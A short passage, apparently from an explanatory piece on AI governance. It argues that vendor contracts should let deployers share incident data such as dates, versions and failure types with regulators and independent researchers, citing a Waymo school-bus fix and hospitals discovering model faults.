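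Contracts with vendors should also let the deployer share incident data with regulators and independent researchers. The data should include the date, the version, the type of failure, and the number of cases the system handled. Outsiders need the dates to judge whether a repair worked, as with Waymo's school-bus fix. If a vendor forbids hospitals from publishing a model's errors, each hospital has to discover the same fault with its own patients.
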